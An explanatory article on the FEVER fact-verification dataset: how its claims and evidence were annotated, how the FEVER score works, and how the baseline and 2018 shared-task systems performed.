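# The FEVER dataset and the move from checking single claims to checking whole texts

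## Checking a claim and checking a text

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is a dataset of 185,445 short English claims, each labeled by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *FEVER* for training and testing fact-checking programs, and much of the later research on automated fact checking builds on it.

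Such programs imitate the work of journalists. Newspapers check their own articles before printing them, and organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check what public figures have already said. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) defined the task for computer scientists as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. According to *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018), a single check can take a trained person from under an hour to a few days, which explains most of the interest in automating the task.

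"Automated fact checking" refers to two different tasks. In claim verification, the program receives a finished claim, usually one sentence long, and decides whether evidence supports or refutes it. The program may have to find that evidence itself. In end-to-end fact checking, the program receives a raw text, such as a speech, an article or a chatbot's answer, and must first work out what in it can be checked. FEVER is a dataset for claim verification, but readers mostly encounter whole texts rather than single claims.

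### From a text to a verdict

Researchers cut the longer task up in different ways. Vlachos and Riedel proposed four stages: extract the statements, turn them into questions, find the answers and reach a verdict. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, put claim detection first, then evidence retrieval, then a verdict with a justification that a reader can follow. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, who had text from language models in mind, listed eight steps, the last of which rewrite the faulty text. Merged, these schemes give six stages:

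1. **Pick out the check-worthy statements**, those that are factual and matter enough to check. Guo and colleagues contrast a figure for COVID-19 cases with "water is wet". Opinions drop out here. So do statements for which nobody could gather evidence, such as the hour at which the speaker woke up.
2. **Split them into atomic claims**, each with a single piece of information (decomposition). A politician who boasts of better employment and better productivity may be right about only one of them, and a verdict of "half true" on the whole sentence hides which.
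3. **Make each claim understandable alone** (decontextualisation). Wang and colleagues give the example "It does not have a king", which nobody can check before replacing "it" with "Canada".
4. **Retrieve evidence** from an encyclopedia, the web or some other collection.
5. **Judge** each claim against that evidence.
6. **Combine** the verdicts into a judgement on the text, or **correct** the text.

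The order of splitting sentences and choosing what to check varies. Wang and colleagues split first, so a fact in an opinionated sentence isn't discarded along with the opinion.

A short passage, invented for this purpose along with the bridge and the architect in it, shows the stages at work:

> The Tarnwick Bridge is the loveliest crossing in the north. It opened in 1931 to a design by Edith Marlow, who also built the town library. It has not closed once since.

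The first sentence is an opinion, so a checker sets it aside. The second contains three claims: the bridge opened in 1931, Marlow designed it, and Marlow built the library. The last sentence adds a fourth. None of these claims can be understood without the passage yet. "It" has to become "the Tarnwick Bridge", and "the town library" presumably means the library in Tarnwick, although the passage never names the town. "Since" needs a date, and the passage gives only 1931, so if that year is wrong, the rewritten claim will contain the same error.

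Suppose a search finds a county history that dates the opening of Marlow's bridge to May 1932, and a newspaper report of an eight-month closure in 1974. The evidence supports the claim about the designer and refutes the claims about the opening year and unbroken service. The search finds nothing about the library. The checker could report that one of the four claims is supported, call the passage unreliable, or rewrite it with the right year and without the last sentence. If it rewrote the passage, it would also have to decide whether to keep the claim about the library.

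A system given only the finished claim "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1931" must find the county history and compare two years, which may be hard. But someone else has already decided that the statement is worth checking, marked where it begins and ends, and worked out what "it" refers to in the passage. The system also doesn't have to judge the rest of the passage. Its score on such claims therefore doesn't reflect the mistakes it would have made in those other steps.

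Skipping the stages and putting one label on an entire article does not work well either. Guo and colleagues object that this treats an article's claims as all correct or all incorrect, and they note that human fact checkers rarely do it.

### Finding evidence and reading it

Document retrieval is search: a program takes a query, here usually the claim itself, and ranks the documents in a collection by how relevant they look. A long-established method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives each word in a document a weight. In its common form the weight is

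tf × log(N / n),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. "The" occurs almost everywhere, so N / n is close to 1 and the logarithm close to zero. "Tarnwick" occurs in a handful of documents and weighs a great deal. The program then ranks documents by how closely their weights match those of the query. Newer "dense" retrievers use a neural network to turn queries and documents into lists of numbers, which lets a passage match a claim even when the two share few words. Many systems add another model that re-orders the best results.

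Claims are harder to use as search queries than questions are. A question usually contains the words needed to find its answer, but a false claim may lack the words needed to find the evidence that refutes it. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this claim without mentioning Fiji.

Once a program has the evidence, it has to read it, and most systems do this using entailment, also called natural language inference. Under the guidelines of the first public challenge on the task, reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, because high probability is enough and the reader may draw on common knowledge,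 such as the fact that a country's president is also a citizen of it. Entailment runs in one direction, so "the bridge opened in May 1932" entails "the bridge opened in the 1930s", but not the reverse. The text must also cover the whole hypothesis. Wang and colleagues discuss the claim that Elon Musk is founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, checked against a source that mentions only that he is CEO. They label such cases "partial support", a category that many datasets lack.

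The early definition did not treat contradiction between two texts as a separate case. Later rounds of the challenge added it, as *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) recounts, so systems had to choose between entailment, contradiction and neither. FEVER's three labels, SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO, follow the same pattern. An entailment system receives the text together with the hypothesis, but a claim verification system has to search for the text, so its verdict may be wrong because it misread the text or because it found the wrong page, even if it read that page correctly.

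### Truth, support and consistency

Vlachos and Riedel's definition is about truth, meaning whether the world is as the claim describes it. A program cannot compare a sentence with the world directly, so it compares the sentence with documents, and most systems assume the documents are right. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

A claim can be supported by a source and still be false, as it would be if the county history misprinted the year and the claim repeated it. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as it would be if Marlow did build the library but no page mentioned it. This distinction explains why some verdicts under FEVER's annotation rules look odd. For example, Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators not to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as REFUTED based on a sentence calling her Colombian. People can hold two citizenships,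 so without more explicit evidence the label should be NOTENOUGHINFO, even though few readers would hesitate to call the claim false.

Checking consistency with a supplied document is narrower still, because there is no search and nothing outside the document counts. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools eleven earlier datasets, uses a strict definition in which a text is consistent if all its factual information agrees with the document, whether or not that information is true. In one of its examples, a news item reports that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 92, but an automatic summary gives her age as 87, which makes the summary inconsistent. If the news item had given the wrong age, a summary that copied it would have counted as consistent.

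The same benchmark includes FEVER claims with the evidence already attached. SUPPORTED claims count as consistent, and all others as inconsistent. This conversion is reasonable for testing summaries, but it puts claims that the evidence contradicts in the same class as claims that the evidence does not address. Attaching the evidence also removes the search, so a high score on this version of FEVER reflects how well a system reads the evidence and is little indication of whether it could have found it.

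### Public claims and machine-written answers

Researchers use fact checking to check what people say in public and to check what language models write, because these models produce fluent but false statements, a fault known as hallucination. The benchmarks after FEVER divide along the same line. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers and found that earlier surveys tended to cover one use or the other. In work on public claims, they write, the program generally helps a human fact checker rather than judging claims on its own. In work on language models, researchers mostly use fact checking to measure or improve the model's output.

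The check-worthiness of a public claim depends on what the public wants to know, which changes with the news. Guo and colleagues observe, for example, that misinformation about COVID-19 mattered more in 2021 than misinformation about the Spanish flu. Wang and colleagues assume instead that a person who asks a language model a question wants every factual claim in the answer to be right. The early stages of checking an answer therefore involve less work selecting claims and more work splitting the text into claims.

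Context also matters differently in checking a claim and checking a text. To check a politician's remark about incomes, a checker has to know the country and the date. Public claims also get repeated, so a checker can often match a new one to an old verdict. A model's answer to a new question may have no earlier verdict to match, but it tends to contain plainer statements than a campaign speech.

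### Datasets before FEVER

Vlachos and Riedel built one of the first public datasets for the task from two fact-checking websites, PolitiFact and the blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4. They examined 221 statements and kept 106, leaving out predictions, claims about causes, statements that did not concern facts, and cases where the journalists had relied on sources not available online. Verdicts used a five-point scale from TRUE to FALSE. For example, when George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, said that real household disposable income was rising, Channel 4 rated the claim half true because the answer depended on the months compared.

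The dataset lists the journalists' sources for each claim, but these are spreadsheets, PDF reports and statistical tables, and nothing marks which part of a document bears on the claim. Vlachos and Riedel also withheld the journalists' written analyses because the wording gave away the verdict. The resulting dataset was realistic but far too small to train a program on.

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, solved the problem of size by collecting 12,836 PolitiFact statements with six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". PolitiFact had published a report and source links for each statement, but Wang's classifiers did not use them. Their only inputs were the words of the statement and, in some versions, details such as the speaker's party, job and record of earlier verdicts. Always guessing the most common label gave 20.8% accuracy on the test set. The best model that used the text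 alone reached 27.0%, and adding all the details about the speaker raised this to 27.4%, a gain of about five statements out of 1,283. Even a higher score would not have amounted to fact checking, because a program that never consults evidence can learn how false statements tend to sound and who tends to make them, but cannot tell whether a plausibly worded statement is true.

The Fake News Challenge of 2017, a competition with 50 teams, did use evidence. Its data came from *Emergent* (Ferreira and Vlachos, 2016), a dataset of 300 claims and 2,595 news articles drawn from a journalism project on rumours. The organisers paired headlines with articles and asked whether each article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, only discussed it or was unrelated to it. This task is called stance detection, but an article's stance is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Ferreira and Vlachos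 give the example of a false story that the singer Robert Plant tore up an $800 million contract to reunite Led Zeppelin. One outlet reported it as fact, another denied it and a third repeated it with the word "reportedly".

The scoring was also flawed. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) found in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* that about 73% of the 75,385 pairs were unrelated. Most of these were easy to spot because the organisers had made them by randomly matching headlines and articles from different topics. A program that identified the unrelated pairs and answered "discuss" for all the others would have scored 0.833, while the winner scored 0.820. More important for later work, the organisers supplied the articles with the headlines, so teams did not have to search for them, and the pairs were based on only 300 claims. Nobody had yet paired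 thousands of claims with the specific sentences that settle them, and Thorne and colleagues set out to do this with Wikipedia.

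## How FEVER was built and what its score measures

Tracing a journalist's verdict back to particular sentences takes a lot of work. According to *FEVEROUS*, a 2021 dataset that followed FEVER, the cost of building detailed evidence sets for claims from fact-checking websites can be prohibitive. Thorne and colleagues instead started from sentences in Wikipedia and had people write claims based on them, so evidence for many of the claims was bound to exist. Other annotators, or the same ones at another time, then labelled the claims and picked out the evidence. All fifty annotators were native speakers of American English, and half of them only wrote claims.

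### Writing the claims

The team used a June 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They took 5,000 of the most visited pages, added the pages those linked to, and drew sentences from the introductions of the resulting 50,000 or so pages.

An annotator saw one randomly chosen sentence from a Wikipedia page and wrote several claims from it, each about a single fact concerning the page's subject. The annotator also had a "dictionary", a list of the terms linked in the sentence, each with the first sentence of its own Wikipedia page. This was a compromise between plain paraphrases, which would have been too easy to verify, and claims drawn freely from what annotators knew, which could not have been checked against Wikipedia. In an example from the guidelines, the source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China describes it as the world's most populous country. An annotator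 could combine the two to write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country, a claim that a program cannot check from the page on India alone.

The annotators then altered their claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Change | Altered claim | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Same meaning |
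| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | Cannot be true if the original is |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Neither follows from it nor contradicts it |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Neither follows from it nor contradicts it |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Implies the original, but does not follow from it |
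| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Follows from the original |

Every claim needed its own label because the kind of change made to a claim does not determine whether it is supported. A rephrased claim should keep the original's support. But if a claim that Obama visited Britain is changed to say he visited France, both could be true, and only a search can show whether Wikipedia mentions the visit to France.

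When altering claims, annotators could use their own knowledge and invent misinformation, which they could not do when writing the original claims. This freedom probably explains some of the odder claims in the copy of the training data hosted on Hugging Face, such as "Buddy Holly's dog's name was Tito Rodriguez" and "Ricky Martin has cried on TV".

In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by inserting "not". The team redesigned the screen to show all six types of change together, and highlighted altered claims that contained "not" to discourage such simple negations. Later researchers still found wording in FEVER's claims that gave away the label.

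The finished claims average 9.4 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The hypotheses in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large entailment dataset that the team used for comparison, average 8.3.

### Labels and evidence sets

In the second task, annotators were given a claim and the page it came from, but not the original sentence. The screen showed the introductions of that page and the pages it linked to. Annotators could add the introduction of any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. The team advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

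The central rule was to judge each claim from the selected sentences alone. Annotators labeled a claim SUPPORTED if those sentences gave strong reason to believe it, and REFUTED if they gave stronger reason to believe it false. An annotator who was still uncertain had to identify what further information would settle the matter and add the sentences that provided it. An evidence set was a minimal group of sentences that was enough for a verdict.

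One of the claims is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." A sentence in the introduction to the page on the riots places them in Los Angeles County, and a sentence on the page for Los Angeles County describes it as the country's most populous county. The two sentences support the claim only together, so the evidence set contains both, and a program has to find both pages and connect them through the name of the county.

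Most claims are less demanding. Only 16.82% require several sentences in combination, and 12.15% require sentences from more than one page. A claim can also have several evidence sets, any one of which is enough. "Led Zeppelin is a band" has thirteen in the training data, of which nine are single sentences and four are pairs from two pages. The annotators did not know which sentence had inspired a claim, so they looked for evidence independently, and for 31.75% of claims they accepted more than one sentence as appropriate.

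NOTENOUGHINFO was meant for claims that no information in Wikipedia could support or refute. Annotators can't establish that in three minutes, so in practice the label means that an annotator looked and found nothing. Some claims with this label are plainly true. One in the training data is "The Existence of God has been argued through the Five Ways", and the Five Ways are Thomas Aquinas's arguments for the existence of God. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that volunteers later found evidence for some of the NOTENOUGHINFO claims in the test set.

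### How the rules treat missing information

A page about a person mentions only some of what is true of that person, so annotators needed to know when one fact ruled out a claim about another. The team wanted them to be cautious. Shakira's being Colombian, for example, was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian". Annotators would have needed something like a sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship.

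The guidelines allow a refutation when only one answer is possible. For example, Wikipedia gives Colin Firth's birthday as 10 September, and the page on Gemini dates the sign from 21 May to 21 June. A person has only one birthday, so the two sentences refute "Colin Firth is a Gemini". Lists of jobs and films do not rule out others. An actor may also be a lawyer, and may have appeared in a film that their page does not mention. To refute a claim that someone was in a film, annotators needed evidence that the person was born after the film's release or debuted some years after it.

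These rules depend on a distinction that is hard to apply. Annotators had to use common sense but leave out their knowledge of the world, yet knowing that people have one birthplace and may have two citizenships is knowledge of the world. They also did not always apply the distinction consistently. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", which FEVER labels REFUTED. The evidence describes Rogue as a superhero in American comic books. By the reasoning applied to Shakira, she could appear in both, so the label should have been NOTENOUGHINFO.

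The boundary between REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO is partly a convention, so a program trained on FEVER can give a reasonable answer about a claim that doesn't match its label.

### Checking the annotators

While labelling, the annotators skipped 1.01% of the claims, found typing errors in 2.11%, and flagged 6.63% as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." The team excluded the flagged claims.

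To see whether annotators agreed on labels, the team gave 7,506 claims, about 4% of the total, to five people each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who chose the same label and Pₑ is the proportion expected if they had chosen at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. FEVER's was 0.6841. If the label frequencies in this sample resembled those in the whole dataset, chance agreement was about 38%, and two annotators gave the same label roughly 80% of the time. SNLI reached a kappa of 0.7 on an easier task, because its annotators had the evidence in front of them.

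Agreement on labels does not measure whether annotators found all the evidence. For 1% of the data, expert "super-annotators" searched the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against the experts' selections, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, meaning that nearly all the sentences they chose were good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. Many of the missed sentences concerned very simple claims. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films.

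Finally, the authors checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% to be correct. Only four had the wrong label. Most of the faulty examples had the right label, but the selected sentences were not enough to justify it. Some wrong labels are glaring. In the training data, the claim "Richard Harris was born on October 25, 2002" is labeled as supported by the Irish actor's page, but that is the day he died.

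The team divided the claims as follows:

| Part | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOTENOUGHINFO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

Researchers train a program on one part of the dataset, adjust it on a second and test it on a part it has not seen. All claims written from a given Wikipedia page are in the same part, so a program is never tested on claims from a page that also supplied training claims. More than half of the training claims are SUPPORTED. The other parts have equal numbers of each class because the organisers randomly discarded claims from the larger classes, so a program that learned to favour SUPPORTED in training will score lower on the test.

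### The FEVER score

Earlier systems could earn full marks by giving the right verdict, whatever their reasons for it. In FEVER, a system must also return sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. In the doctoral thesis *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, Thorne explains that this follows the practice of human fact checkers, who find evidence before giving a verdict.

Label accuracy ignores those sentences and is simply the share of claims with the right label. The FEVER score adds a condition. Let S be the set of sentences that the system returns for a claim. The claim earns one point if

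1. the system's label matches the annotated label, and
2. that label is NOTENOUGHINFO, or S contains every sentence of at least one annotated evidence set.

The FEVER score is the number of points a system earns divided by the number of claims. Thorne and colleagues specify that a system earns no points for finding only part of an evidence set, and that where a claim has several sets, finding one complete set satisfies the evidence requirement.

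In the competition, the organisers scored only the first five evidence sentences a system submitted for each claim. Their scoring program, sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, ignores any others without a penalty.

The table below applies both measures to four claims and a set of invented answers.

| Claim | Annotated label and evidence | System's answer | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
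| The Rodney King riots claim | SUPPORTED; one sentence on the riots and one on the county | SUPPORTED; the sentence on the riots only | 1 | 0 |
| "Led Zeppelin is a band" | SUPPORTED; any of thirteen sets | SUPPORTED; one complete set and three irrelevant sentences | 1 | 1 |
| "Shakira is Canadian" | NOTENOUGHINFO; none | NOTENOUGHINFO; none | 1 | 1 |
| "Schindler's List received no awards" | REFUTED; a sentence on the film's seven Academy Awards | SUPPORTED; that same sentence | 0 | 0 |
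| **Average** | | | **75%** | **50%** |

The system gives the right label for the riots, but its evidence is incomplete because it doesn't include the county's population. The system may have guessed, or the information may have been in its training data. For *Schindler's List*, it finds the right sentence but misreads it and gives the wrong label. Label accuracy counts the first case as correct, while the FEVER score counts neither. The FEVER score can never exceed label accuracy because every answer it counts as correct must also have the right label.

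The irrelevant sentences about Led Zeppelin don't lower the FEVER score as long as the first five sentences include a complete set of evidence. The competition organisers also reported evidence precision, the share of returned sentences that annotators had selected, but they ranked systems by the FEVER score, so it makes sense for a system to return five sentences.

A third of the test claims are NOTENOUGHINFO and need no evidence, so a program that always gives this answer gets 33.33% on both label accuracy and the FEVER score. Guessing labels at random also gives a label accuracy of about 33%, but a lower FEVER score, because a correct guess of SUPPORTED or REFUTED counts only if the program also provides the right evidence sentences.

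The scorer compares a system's label and evidence sentences with the annotated ones, but it doesn't test whether the system derived the label from the evidence. A program that found a complete evidence set by matching words and guessed the right label from the claim's phrasing would receive full credit.

The score can also be too harsh. A system gets no credit for returning a valid sentence outside the annotated sets, and the ordinary annotators missed more than a quarter of the evidence that the experts found. Vlachos, one of FEVER's authors, has since criticised this kind of scoring. In *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026) object that exact matching may dismiss valid evidence that nobody annotated, and that restricting evidence to Wikipedia is unrealistic. They explain that exact matching is attractive because a few lines of code can check evidence drawn from a fixed collection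 of numbered sentences, whereas evidence from the open web may express the same fact in different words or establish the verdict in another way.

### The first system

To show how hard the task was, Thorne and colleagues built a baseline, a fairly simple system that others could compare theirs with. Its three parts run in sequence.

The first retrieves documents with a search component from DrQA, an earlier program for answering questions from Wikipedia. The component applies TF-IDF weights to single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then returns the five pages whose weights are most similar to the claim's. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* lists 5,416,537 pages in the collection.

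The second part ranks the sentences on those pages by the same kind of similarity and keeps the top five. The third joins these sentences into one passage and passes it to an entailment model along with the claim. The team tried two entailment models. One was a small neural network from the Fake News Challenge that used word frequencies and the overall similarity of the texts. The other was a decomposable attention model, which matches words in the claim with related words in the evidence, compares them and combines the results. The attention model did much better, and the team used it in the final system.

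The entailment model had to learn from pairs of claims and evidence, but NOTENOUGHINFO claims have no evidence. The team tried substituting either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that the search component ranked first for the claim. In a test with annotated evidence, the model trained on random sentences was more accurate, at 88.00% against 80.82%. In the full system, however, it had a lower FEVER score on the development set, at 23.53% against 32.57% for the model trained on sentences from the top-ranked page.

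A random sentence is usually unrelated to the claim, so the model could learn that unrelated text means NOTENOUGHINFO. A real search usually returns sentences on the right topic that may not settle the claim, and the model trained on random sentences tended to mistake these for support or refutation. The score was higher in the isolated test because the random sentences made that test easier.

On the test set, the final baseline system had a label accuracy of 50.91% and a FEVER score of 31.87%. It clearly learned something about labels, but its FEVER score was lower than the 33.33% a program would get by always answering NOTENOUGHINFO. Thorne and colleagues report that the baseline scored 27.45% on the competition's larger test set.

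The 19-point gap between the two figures consists of claims the system labelled correctly without returning a complete evidence set. Some were lucky guesses. For others, it returned part of the evidence, or evidence the annotators had missed.

### Where the baseline went wrong

The system runs three parts in sequence, so a wrong answer might come from any of them. The team separated their effects with oracle tests, which replace the output of one or more parts with a perfect answer. The resulting score is the best the system could reach if the replaced parts made no mistakes.

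For document retrieval, they counted the claims for which the five pages included everything needed. This was true of 55.30% of the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. These two classes make up two-thirds of the development set, and the calculation counts every NOTENOUGHINFO claim as correct, so the highest possible score is

2/3 × 55.30% + 1/3 × 100% ≈ 70.20%.

After the system had cut the pages down to five sentences, complete evidence remained for 44.22% of the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, which lowers the maximum to 62.81%. The development set results, with the entailment model trained on sentences from the top-ranked page, are as follows:

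| What the baseline does itself | What an oracle supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Sentence selection and labels | 70.20% |
| Document retrieval and sentence selection | Labels | 62.81% |
| Labels | Annotated evidence | 80.82% |
| Everything | Nothing | 32.57% |

Failing to find the right pages lowers the score by about 30 points, and choosing the wrong sentences from those pages lowers it by another seven. Thorne and colleagues conclude that selecting the evidence sentences is the hardest part of the task, but their figures support this only if selecting a sentence includes finding its page.

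Retrieving more pages would have helped the search. With one page per claim, it found all the documents needed for 25.31% of the claims that required evidence, and with 100 pages, it found them for 86.59%. But each additional page also adds sentences to sort through.

The drop from 62.81% to 32.57% is as large as the loss from document retrieval. If the entailment model had been as accurate with retrieved sentences as it was with annotated ones (80.82%), the score would have been roughly 51%, counting only the claims that could still be scored correct. The model did much worse because most of the text it received was irrelevant. On the test set, only 10.79% of the sentences the system returned were ones that annotators had chosen. This figure is low partly because the system always returned five sentences, so precision couldn't exceed 20% for a claim with a single annotated sentence.

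Another experiment supports this explanation. When the team gave the model the full introductions of the correct pages instead of the annotated sentences, its accuracy fell from 80.82% to 63.68%, even though the introductions still contained all the evidence. Selecting sentences loses some evidence, but it also removes text that the model handles badly. When the team removed the selection step from the full system, label accuracy fell by about ten points.

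They also examined 961 of the system's errors on the test set by hand. In 58.27% of them, the search found no correct evidence. In 13.84%, the search found suitable evidence but the entailment model chose the wrong label. In 28.51%, the label was right but the evidence did not meet the requirements. These groups overlap slightly.

Some of the errors came from the dataset rather than the system. In 21.85% of the cases, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed, which is roughly consistent with their recall of 72.36%. Thirteen claims had the wrong label. Eleven could be settled without evidence because they were true by definition or contradicted themselves. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the annotated evidence because of confusion over names or inconsistencies between Wikipedia pages. For example, one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and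 another ranked it 42nd. The score of 31.87% therefore understates the baseline's performance, though the analysis does not give a corrected figure.

The dataset's size was useful. When the team trained the decomposable attention model on fewer than 6,000 examples, its accuracy was unstable. With more data, its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples and passed that of the simpler network. The few hundred claims in the earlier evidence-based datasets would have been too few to show which of the two models was better.

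### What the claims leave out

FEVER's guidelines remove many of the difficulties of checking ordinary prose. Claims must name their subject instead of using "he", "it" or "the country". Each claim contains one fact, so a checker doesn't need to split it. Some claims are still ambiguous. In "David Beckham was with United", the annotator knew that the claim came from Beckham's page and could take "United" to mean Manchester United, but a program given only the claim could confuse it with the airline. The dataset records the page, but the FEVER paper argues that systems should use this information only during training and development.

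FEVER's claims also lack vague and cautious wording. The guidelines prohibit "might be" and "it is reported that", and the annotators agreed to flag claims with "many", "several", "popular" or "famous" as ambiguous. Such words are common in news reports and language models' answers, where they change what would count as a refutation, but a program trained on FEVER has few examples of them to learn from.

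Annotators were also asked to flag anything about death, recent large-scale disasters, and controversial religious or social matters. This was probably prudent for a public dataset, but it excludes many of the subjects people most want fact-checked and leaves claims such as "Sully is a form of media" and "Land Rover makes cars".

The annotators ignored differences of tense that did not affect the meaning, so "Frank Sinatra is a musician" counts as supported although Sinatra died in 1998. They considered dates only when a claim mentioned one. For example, "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" can be refuted because Armstrong was dead by then.

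FEVER's evidence comes only from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, so a fact further down the page doesn't count, even if it settles the claim. Introductions are short, dense summaries, which makes them much easier to search than full articles or the web. A system also doesn't have to decide which sources to trust. Annotators were told in the guidelines that some of the Wikipedia text might be inaccurate and that checking it was not their job.

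### Why the labels are not "true" and "false"

Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. The claim about India's border shows why this was wise. In June 2017, Wikipedia called China the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken China, so the 2017 text supports a claim that is now false.

The FEVER paper describes the task as difficult but feasible, and offers the dataset as a challenging testbed in the hope of stimulating progress on "claim verification against textual sources". It acknowledges that the evidence annotations could not be complete, and recommends that people later review the sentences that the scorer marked as wrong. It does not present the baseline as a fact checker for speeches or news articles. The University of Sheffield framed the work more broadly when it introduced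 a blog post by Mittal, a co-author and Amazon scientist, with the challenge of stopping the spread of "fake news".

"FEVER: a large-scale dataset for Fact Extraction and VERification" states an expectation that systems developed on FEVER will be portable to other textual sources, but all its experiments used Wikipedia. Its only test of transfer was in the other direction, and it went badly. A decomposable attention model trained on SNLI labelled 38.54% of FEVER's development claims correctly, even with the annotated evidence supplied, while the same type of model trained on FEVER reached at least 80.82%.

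## What systems achieved on FEVER

In July 2018, FEVER's creators opened a public competition on the 19,998 claims they had held back. Teams had four days to submit labels and evidence, without access to the correct answers. Thorne and colleagues report that 23 teams entered and 19 beat the baseline's FEVER score of 27.45%. The winner, UNC-NLP from the University of North Carolina, scored 64.21%, with a label accuracy of 68.21%.

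The baseline was a low bar. Only 15 of the 23 entries beat the 33.33% that a program gets by always answering NOTENOUGHINFO.

### How the winning system worked

UNC-NLP kept the baseline's sequence of finding pages, choosing sentences and judging the claim, but replaced the component for each step. It found pages whose titles shared keywords with the claim and ranked them partly by page views. A neural network then compared the claim with every sentence on those pages. The team had trained this network to classify sentences as evidence or not, with annotated evidence as positive examples and other sentences as negative ones. An entailment model took the chosen sentences as one string and assigned a label. It also received the similarity scores from the previous step, which gave some indication of which sentences mattered most.

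Matching titles works well on FEVER because claims have to name their subject. In *WikiCheck*, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021) measured how much names help in searches with Wikipedia's own search engine. Searching for the whole claim found on average 62.8% of the pages containing the annotated evidence, and asking for fifty results instead of ten raised this by only two percentage points. Adding a separate search for each name in the claim found 87.9%, with about six pages returned per claim.

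Page views helped because FEVER's creators had started from Wikipedia's most visited pages when they collected sentences for the claims, so a popular page was more likely to be the right one. Thorne and colleagues describe the winner's method as a clever use of a bias in the dataset. The method would be much less useful for checking claims about little-known subjects.

### What the score rewarded

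The leading teams chose to return very different amounts of evidence. In the table below, recall is the share of SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims for which a system returned a complete evidence set. The last column gives the FEVER score each system would have had if all its labels had been right, calculated as in the baseline's oracle tests.

| System | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score | Score with perfect labels |
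|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.27% | 70.91% | 68.21% | 64.21% | 80.61% |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16% | 82.84% | 67.62% | 62.52% | 88.56% |
| Athene | 23.61% | 85.19% | 65.46% | 61.58% | 90.13% |
| Papelo | 92.18% | 50.02% | 61.08% | 57.36% | 66.68% |
| Baseline | 11.28% | 47.87% | 48.84% | 27.45% | 65.25% |

More than 90% of the sentences Papelo returned were annotated evidence, but it found complete evidence for only half the claims that needed it. Even if it had labeled every claim correctly, it could barely have passed the winner's score. Athene, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, returned mostly irrelevant sentences but lost no points for them, because the FEVER score ignores precision. A reader who had to check the evidence by hand would probably prefer Papelo's output.

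Athene's search found enough evidence to allow a score of 90%, but it came third because its labels were less accurate than UNC-NLP's. Thorne and colleagues note that teams with higher recall than the winner could have overtaken it with a better classifier. One withdrawn entry had the highest recall of all, 86.07%, but a label accuracy of exactly 33.33% and a FEVER score of 28.67%, as one would expect if the program found the evidence and then gave every claim the same label.

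Papelo and the baseline found complete evidence for similar shares of the claims, but Papelo's FEVER score was 30 points higher. The baseline's label accuracy was 21 points above its FEVER score. For Papelo, the gap was under four points, so its correct labels nearly always came with any required evidence.

The competition was less informative about which entailment model was best. Teams gave their models different sentences, so Thorne and colleagues found it difficult to separate a model's effect from that of the steps before it.

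### From trained pipelines to language models

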